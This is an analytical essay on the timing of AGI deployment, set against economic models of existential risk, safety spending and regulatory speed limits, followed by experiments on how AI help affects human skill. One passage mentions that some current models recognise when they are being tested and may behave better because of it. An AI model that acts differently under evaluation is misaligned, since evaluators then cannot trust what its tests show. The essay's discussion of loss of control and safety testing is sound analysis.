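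Diminishing returns mean that ten more years are worth less to someone who already expects 1,390 than to someone who expects 30. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He models this by raising the number of life-years to a power, and takes his main value for the exponent, 0.74, from studies of how people value health. This adjustment lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 to 93 percent in the simple choice between launching now and never launching. However, the studies covered lifespans of ordinary length. To apply their results to 1,400 years, Bostrom has to assume that people's attitudes follow the same curve far beyond any lifespan people have experienced.

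### Why the old and the young should disagree

The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50 percent and again falls by a tenth each year, a frail woman who expects to live 8 more years should want to launch immediately, since waiting is worthwhile for her only if the risk is above 54 percent. A young man who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk has fallen to 13 percent. People who are poor or in pain also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, because they would be risking a hard life for a chance at a better one.

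Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, should therefore prefer an earlier launch than the population average would suggest. Poor countries have younger populations, which favors a later launch, but Bostrom thinks poorer people probably still have fewer years left on average.

The argument also depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view, the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain from a successful one, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom suspects that people who hold this view are really thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age now. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month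 of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

That study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would accept a large risk to everybody else to do so. Bostrom notes that a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, because young people also care about their parents and grandparents.

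His case for priority also assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits. He mentions that the leading country's citizens might gain more than others, but leaves this outside the model. If a treatment for ageing took 20 years to reach poor countries, many of the people whose interests were supposed to justify the hurry would face the same risk as everyone else but die before the treatment reached them.

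### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Until AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall" in the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems.

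The stopping rule explains why this favours a short pause between building AGI and deploying it widely. In the basic model, when safety work cuts the risk by 70 percent a year, people should wait if the risk is above 2 percent. At 25 percent a year they should wait only if it is above 8 percent, and at 5 percent a year only if it is above 32 percent. Suppose AGI arrives with a 30 percent risk. Four months of progress at 70 percent a year lowers the risk to 20 percent, and a further year at 25 percent lowers it to 15 percent. If progress then slows to 5 percent a year, the risk is below the 32 percent threshold, so they should launch after a pause of 16 months.

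In many of the scenarios he tries, Bostrom finds that it is even worth reaching AGI sooner than companies otherwise would, so that the period of rapid safety progress starts earlier. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Amodei wants companies to slow the growth of AI capability now, before they reach AGI, although he feels the harm delay can do personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He and Bostrom agree that researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones, but they disagree about when such systems arrive. If current models are already similar enough to AGI for safety work on them to carry over, as Amodei's argument requires, the most useful period for safety research may have begun, and rushing ahead would waste it. If AGI will work very differently, Bostrom has the better case for saving the pause until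 later.

The decision should also respond to evidence. In another version of the model, the first AGI's level of risk is unknown, with seven equally likely possibilities from 1 to 99 percent. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. Before any testing, the average risk is 50 percent. If we ignore the safety work itself, one pass would lower that estimate to about 20 percent, and one failure would raise it to about 80.

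Developers should therefore launch early if the system passes a run of tests and keep working on it if it fails, which a fixed launch date wouldn't allow. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers will act on the results. He also assumes that the system doesn't behave better because it recognises the test, though some current models can recognise when they are being tested.

Medicine might also improve without AGI. If another treatment had already cut the death rate to that of a 20-year-old, *m*₀ and *m*₁ would be equal, and under the basic stopping rule people would wait until the risk had almost vanished. With discounting and a better life after launch, they would wait longer than they would without the treatment, but not indefinitely. Bostrom says that even the firm prospect of such a treatment could justify waiting up to 50 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely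 the treatment is, so the short waits in his main results apply to a world where only superintelligence can defeat ageing.

### What people want besides a longer life

The most serious objection to the model is that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Häggström accepts that Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but objects that he includes only others who are alive today. Häggström guesses that an ordinary person would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for 1,000 years of life. If such a person cared only about their own lifespan, those 1,000 years would have to be worth at most about 1 percent more to them than the life they already expect. More plausibly, they also care about something the model leaves out, such as the survival of their family or of humanity.

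Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may care about future generations, and that their stated wishes may differ from what would benefit them personally. Häggström calls it paternalism to override those wishes. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that pursues longer lives for people at a 95 percent risk of killing them all. The basic model favours an immediate launch at 95 percent risk only if safety work would remove less than about 0.06 percent of the risk each year. So the model doesn't generally favour such a gamble, but one can still object that it should never do so.

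The simple rule has a deeper problem. In another footnote, Bostrom writes that the chance of disaster can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The rule therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a plan certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The average lifespan under that plan is 42 years, which is more than 40, so the plan passes. Almost everyone would call it monstrous. If anything, the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. The rule can't account for either objection because it only adds up life-years.

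The model also counts only deaths. Bostrom argues that people could tolerate an even higher chance of *misaligned* superintelligence, perhaps as high as 100 percent on his assumptions, because such an AI might not kill everyone. If the survivors permanently lost control of their future, many people would call that a catastrophe, but it would count as a success in the model as long as they lived long and pleasant lives.

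Häggström fears that policymakers will take these numbers literally. He accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability, since Bostrom can always say he was only calculating what the person-affecting view implies. Bostrom does state this limit plainly, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When he posted the paper online, he also advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and said other important factors would affect which timing was best overall. He added that the analysis including future generations might never get done.

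Those warnings are clear, but "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is easier to remember. So is Bostrom's remark that if nobody builds AGI, everyone dies, which wolajacy repeats almost word for word in arguing against a pause. The remark is true of people now alive if nothing else cures ageing. But when to launch is a separate question, and Bostrom's own answer includes a pause in many of the cases he considers.

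### Whether safety will improve, and who could wait

In Bostrom's model, how long to wait depends largely on how fast safety work reduces risk, a rate he assumes. Nobody has measured it for a superintelligence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Developers hope that AIs will solve this problem while those AIs are also rapidly improving AI. If they do, a short pause at the end could be extremely valuable, as Bostrom supposes. If they fail, the safety gains expected from the pause may never come, and people who hurried towards AGI to get them will have given up time for nothing.

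The value of a pause depends on how it is carried out as well as when, and Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that they needed more. A pause that exempted national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight. And if each new group of decision-makers were young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each might postpone the launch again.

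Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is only a few months, too short even for the 16-month pause in the example above. Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, reports that he thinks a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, but doubts that companies and countries under competitive pressure would slow down voluntarily.

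Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. His goal is much stricter than Bostrom's. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, reducing it from 50 percent to Bostrom's threshold of 19 percent takes 9.4 years, while reducing it to 1 percent takes 37. Either delay would require rivals to cooperate for much longer than any company's present lead would last.

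## Economic models of growth, catastrophe and speed limits

Bostrom's timing rule weighs the deaths during a delay against the risk the delay removes. Economists have built models that add factors such as income, spending on safety and limits on the speed of development. Nobody has measured the danger from AI, so economists invent a figure or borrow someone else's estimate. The models are still useful for finding which assumptions change the answer.

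### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which appeared in a journal the following year, the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes people's consumption grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate. Each year of using it also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. People should use it for another year as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

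where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 by standard valuations and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, *δ* × *v* is 12 percent, which is more than 10 percent, so people should never start. If the risk is 1 percent, they should continue until *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when *γ* is 3, a quarter as much.

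| *γ* | Years of using AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In the top row, *v* equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 when the logarithm is 4, meaning consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth a year, and the chance of surviving 40 years at a 1 percent yearly risk is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. So people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 55 times richer.

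Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a *v* of only 2.5, so for them even a 2 percent yearly risk would be worth taking at first, while the average American should refuse it.

Jones then considers a one-time gamble in which adopting AI may kill everyone at once. If people survive, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and the death rate stays at 1 percent. The next table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

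| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth is worth so little when *γ* is 2 because well-being then has an upper limit. It equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption compared with today's, so it is 6 now and can never exceed 7. Jones gives later years less weight, and with that weighting ordinary growth would already bring average future well-being to 6.5. Infinite consumption would add only another 0.5, so people should refuse it if the chance of extinction is above 0.5/7, or 7.1 percent.

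Longer lives have no such ceiling, because an extra year of life is worth a whole year no matter how rich the person is. With *γ* at 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if AI added nothing to growth. Bostrom's results depend on the same trade of life-years against risk, so this finding isn't independent support for them.

In Jones's model, discounting the future less can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because births continue at the same rate and the population grows faster forever.

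The 91 percent limit depends on people without AI never finding another way to live longer. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate after a century, the limit would fall to about 39 percent, with the other assumptions unchanged. Even the 39 percent limit depends on valuing a larger population in proportion to its size, which many people who care about future generations would not accept.

Jones admits that the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up". Like Bostrom, he treats a chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of the same share of the population. He leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model in a post, *'The AI Dilemma'*, and added the option of a pause. After Houlden corrected an error in his code in 2025, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile.

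### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and considers how much people should pay to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. For comparison, Covid had a death rate of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national output by limiting economic activity.

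In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national output, or about $13,400 per person, every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This counts only people alive today. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5 percent of output.

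Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk varied from 0 to 2 percent and the share of it that spending could remove varied from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations. But it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. In the main example, the best level of spending is zero if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

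These proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean large spending has a two-in-three chance of being right. The least certain input is how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. In the main example, spending more than a year and a half of national output lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, and nobody knows whether the real cost is higher or lower. Growiec and Prettner also conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial investment in safety. Someone who accepts that conclusion can still oppose slowing AI down, since a government could fund safety research while AI capability advances as before.

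### When faster growth lowers total risk

Jones's models assume that a society without AI faces no risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops this assumption. If the world already has dangerous technologies, stopping technological progress isn't safe, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain if it lasts long enough.

They first consider state risk, which builds up with time like Gan's state hazard. In an invented example, humanity spends 50 years at a stage with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and another 100 years at a stage with 0.5 percent, and then becomes safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.5, or 0.55, which gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each stage, and the chance falls to 24 percent. If humanity instead stays at the first stage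 forever, the chance passes 60 percent within a thousand years and keeps rising.

Speeding up helps here only if the world eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if it never does, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary acceleration can't make it more likely. But the philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who believe in a safer future mostly assert it without giving strong arguments.

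Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer people buy more safety. As people's consumption rises, giving up a little of it reduces their well-being less, while the future they could lose becomes more valuable. Even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last, a sensible government may therefore spend enough on protection that risk rises at first and then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as a country grows richer. Acceleration brings forward the time when people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. The prospect of a better future also gives people a reason to protect themselves more carefully now.

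All of this applies to speeding up technology as a whole, including the technology that keeps people safe. The paper includes a counterexample in which dangerous technology can be sped up but safety improves only as time passes. Acceleration can then turn a survivable future into certain disaster. Suppose that inspectors and courts need ten years before they can control AI, and that AI becomes dangerous after eight years at normal speed or four at double speed. If the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent a year from that point until the controls are ready, the total risk is about 4 percent at normal speed and 11 percent at double speed.

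A deliberate push for more capable AI looks more like this counterexample than like balanced growth. AI may speed up safety research too, but elections, treaties and court cases will not move ten times faster just because software does. The argument is therefore a good reason not to treat economic stagnation as safe, but a much weaker reason to accelerate AI in particular.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, which, like Gan's step hazard, comes with each advance. If each experiment is equally dangerous no matter when people run it, only cancelling experiments reduces this risk. But experiments may be more dangerous when people rush them. If the hazard per month rises with the square of the speed, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard and halves the number of months, so the total hazard doubles.

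Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in the abstract of a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". This is compatible with wanting AI to advance more slowly than it does now, because a positive rate can still be below the present one.

### Learning before adopting

All of these calculations treat the danger as fixed, but people may learn more about it before they have to decide, and how they learn matters. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 20 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of 30. Adopting it now is worth 8 − 6, or 2, on average. If people could learn the truth by waiting a year, and the delay reduced the gain to 9, they would adopt it only in the good case, and waiting would be worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2, on average.

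If people can discover the danger only by using the technology, waiting doesn't help, but they could try it at a tenth of full scale. They would lose 3 instead of 30 in the bad case, and gain 9.1 in the good case because they would keep a tenth of the first year's benefit. The trial's expected value is 7.28 − 0.6, or about 6.7, which is almost as good as learning by waiting and much better than adopting at full scale immediately.

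Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model a society that learns as time passes. Jones cites their finding that it can be best to delay adoption when the harm is hard to reverse. Joshua Gans (2025) models learning from use. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the first model leads to gradual adoption, while in the second, learning generally favours faster adoption. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

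*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning at once. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and it can't undo any step. The company wants to take more risk than society does, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't.

The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The company can choose any pace below the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given the information it has, and adjusts it as new evidence arrives.

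Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences it might have. If the company knows nothing extra and goes as fast as the rule allows, society does as well as it would under direct control. If the company chooses to go slower, something has made it cautious even though it is risk-loving, and society, which is more cautious still, benefits too. They also prove that this is the only such rule the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, provided the technology has a finite number of levels.

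The proof supports the form of the rule but gives no figure for the limit. To calculate one, a regulator would need to know how likely the technology is to be bad and how much damage it would do at each scale, which is most of what people disagree about. The authors think the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. Their result also assumes that the company obeys.

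### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

A government that slows AI down may want to promise that the danger will never exceed a certain level and that its own companies won't fall behind a rival. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether it can keep both promises. Gan's model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. In the model, going through this period at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

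The first promise caps the hazard at about 4.9 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The second sets a deadline for each level of capability, at most 12 months after AI would reach it at full speed. At full speed, the company uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for research that makes AI more capable, and 5 percent for safety research.

Whether the promises are compatible depends on how productive safety research is. Gan sets productivity at 1 when a month of it, at the usual 5 percent share, removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A lower limit on the productivity needed follows in four steps:

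1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month merely from being in use. This is 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. With all computing power devoted to safety and a productivity of 1, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole task takes about 17.2 months.
4. The company has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay.

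Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57. If it might be lower, no rule can guarantee both promises.

This limit is generous, since a company that devoted everything to safety would never develop the final model. In Gan's practical plan, the company first spends 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, without making its AI more capable. Its computing power quadruples in that time. It can then do the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The plan works if productivity is at least 0.69.

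| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it guarantee both promises? | Loss to customers over five years | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, with a cheaper version of the plan | 4.1% | 8% |

The loss is only 13 percent over five years, but it all falls in the first 30 months, when customers receive nothing. They get full service afterwards. It is hard to imagine a company, or the hospitals and offices that rely on it, accepting this. In the version with a smaller loss, the company learns for only 7.5 months, and customers then get 39 percent of the computing power while development resumes.

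A ceiling on the monthly hazard does not by itself keep the total risk low. A hazard at the ceiling of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plan reduces the chance to 8 percent because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end. A regulator concerned with the total risk should therefore limit that as well as the monthly rate.

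Gan also tests when a 12-month pause would help most. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results keep their value, the best time is the beginning, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge becomes useless for later models, the best time is month 9, and the chance falls to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent if the pause starts at once. So even on assumptions close to Bostrom's reasons for pausing later, waiting lowers the risk by only three percentage points. In this scenario, though, three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, so a pause that starts too late misses most of the risk it could have prevented.

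Gan also estimates the effect of slowing down if safety research achieved nothing. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because state hazard would have longer to build up. An early 12-month pause would lower it by 4.7 points, because the company would have more computing power afterwards and pass through the dangerous levels faster. But that benefit could disappear if rushing makes each advance riskier.

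Most of the figures for the danger come from the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75 percent, the year of permitted delay and the 40 percent risk that would remain with outside safety assessments. Gan treated those assessments as a 12-month pause and worked backwards to find how productive safety research must be to reduce the risk that much. The productivity of 1 therefore depends on one group's guesses and one modelling choice. Gan supplied the division of computing power and several other inputs as illustrations, and describes the scenario's numbers as judgements, not estimates.

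Other forecasters think the danger is much smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent, with the ceiling and everything else unchanged, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21. The more worrying assumption is that safety knowledge from early models protects later ones. If half of that knowledge doesn't carry over, the minimum rises above 1. The arithmetic is sound whatever the inputs, but nobody has yet shown that real safety research can halve the hazard of a future model even once in a known time.

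### Who gives up the computing power

A company could also take computing power for safety research from serving its customers, which wouldn't delay AI. Gan's second paper compares this with taking it from the research that makes AI more capable. Customers lose either way, because slowing that research makes them wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the company can give them once the research is finished.

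Which source involves the smaller loss depends largely on how much of this computing power customers could use. If they would receive more than 63.5 percent of the total after the final model is ready, they lose less by giving up some service now. If they would receive less, the company should take some computing power from capability research as well. Taking a total of about two months' worth of service from customers early would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to 51 percent, or a 25 percent chance to 14 percent, without delaying any new model.

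Within that budget, also slowing capability research would improve the result by less than one percentage point. If the assumptions about safety research are right, this is evidence that some extra safety doesn't require slower AI. It is little evidence that slowing is unnecessary, because there would still be a 51 percent chance of losing control, which would be a catastrophe. The answer also depends on how a company uses its computing power now. According to one leading company's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that with shares like those, capability research is the cheaper source of computing power.

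### When a rival can react

In Gan's model the deadline represents a rival, but the rival never responds to the regulator. Real companies and governments do respond, and they don't receive the full benefit of being careful. If a life is valued at $10 million, a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $1,000 to each American. The company that pays for the measure receives almost none of that benefit and may fall behind its competitors. Jones thinks the outcome is almost certainly inefficient without government intervention, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

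*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026, draft) models teams competing to build powerful AI. The teams may invest less in safety than a planner who cared about everyone would. Trust between teams and a large lead both improve the result. If the necessary safety work takes four months, a team that is six months ahead can do it and still win, while a team that is two months ahead has to choose between doing the work and keeping its lead.

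Currie also finds that when racing makes people richer, they eventually stop because they have more to lose. This resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that wealth leads to caution. But a commenter on an early version of their work, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. The objection is strong because a rich country that expects to lose everything if its rival wins has little reason to hold back to protect its wealth. The Kuznets curve therefore depends on countries being able to spend on safety without becoming vulnerable to each other.

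Other economists have modelled the race itself, and Gan describes two of these models. In the first, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), each company decides once how to divide its resources between speed and safety. In the second, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), companies adjust their pace as the race goes on. The second is closer to reality, since a company that sees its rival slow down can do the same.

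### Lost skill as a missing cost

The acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In Jones's table it ranges from 1.9 to 95 percent, depending on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls and what AI does for health, so anyone who quotes one of these limits should state the assumptions with it. Conclusions about delay vary less between models. Bostrom, Gan, and Koh and Sanguanmoo describe the danger in different ways, but they all make the value of waiting depend mainly on what people learn or do in the meantime.

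None of these models measures the loss of human capability. Jones counts consumption and years of life, so people who could no longer reason without a machine would count as no worse off if they were rich and healthy. Gan counts the services customers receive from AI, so growing dependence would count as a benefit. Growiec and Prettner come closest, because they include gradual disempowerment and permanent incapacitation among the routes to existential catastrophe, but a society can lose valuable skills long before it reaches either.

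Adding this loss to Jones's model is simple. Suppose that AI succeeds but people's loss of skill makes every year of life worth a fraction *q* less. The gamble is then worth taking only if

(1 − *δ*)(1 − *q*) × value with AI > value without AI.

With *γ* at 2, growth of 10 percent and no change in lifespan, the value without AI is 95.1 percent of the value with it. Losing 5 percent of the value with AI would therefore cancel the benefit of growing five times as fast, so no risk of extinction would be acceptable. If AI also doubled life expectancy, a 10 percent loss would lower the acceptable risk only from 29 to 21 percent.

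Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit could account for lost skill if a regulator knew how to measure it. They mention side effects that become visible only after enough time, however widely people use the technology. Deskilling may be one of them, because a doctor who starts relying on AI this year won't immediately forget how to diagnose patients. If so, doubling its users would teach a company little about the harm, and a regulator that watched only for early accidents would raise the limit too soon.

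## Experiments on how AI help affects human skill

Regulators could start measuring lost skill with controlled experiments. Participants need to take the final test without AI, because otherwise their scores would reflect the combined performance of the person and the machine. Testing for deskilling requires participants who already have the skill, while testing for never-skilling requires giving participants something new to learn. Most trials so far have studied learning. The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills comes from an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

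### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first trial, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The model already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the model without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

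The second trial repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Each took about 15 minutes or less. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no-AI group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
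| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. The researchers therefore dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. If those 43 had been included and had solved a fifth of the final problems, the no-AI group's average would have been about 60 percent, close to the AI group's 57. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took without AI at the start. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

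Skipping doesn't explain the whole gap. In the second trial, the AI group solved 79 percent of the problems they attempted, and the group without AI solved 83 percent. But the group without AI had just solved 11 more problems on their own, so their lead may come from practice rather than from damage to the AI users.

### Asking for hints and asking for answers

Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users in the second trial how they had used it.

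| Use of AI | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No-AI group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had AI, and almost all the loss was among those who asked for answers. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this doesn't show that hints are harmless. The 37 people who ignored the AI (third row) worked under almost the same conditions as the no-AI group, yet they scored 12 points higher. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and people who asked for answers may have been less so. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, but it contained only three easy problems.

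*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same difficulty. People who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The researchers randomly varied the cost of help, but participants chose whether to ask for it.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied never-skilling at work. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, written instructions and web search. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI. They also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing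 questions for the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, a skill that people need when they check code an AI has written. Programmers without AI got more practice at this because they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group. Some of those errors forced them to work out how Trio handles several operations at once. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more by working through these errors.

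By watching screen recordings, the researchers identified six ways of using the assistant.

| Style of use | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
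| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The last style is almost the same as the first, except for the follow-up questions. If those questions caused the difference, workers could let AI write their code and still learn from it. But only two people used this style, which is far too few to show that, and they may have been better programmers already. The overall comparison between the two halves is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to them.

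In two of their early pilot studies, about 25 to 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, a problem that can affect online trials in general. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online. They asked people not to use outside help, but secret AI use could still have distorted their results in either direction.

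The most famous study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays and described an "accumulation of cognitive debt" among those who used AI. Liu and colleagues cite it, along with Shen and Tamkin's trial, as an example of research limited by small samples. Brain activity is also harder to interpret than a test score, because lower activity may mean that a person is thinking less or that the task has become easier.

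### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI on nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. The trial covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints and withhold the answers. A third group had no AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

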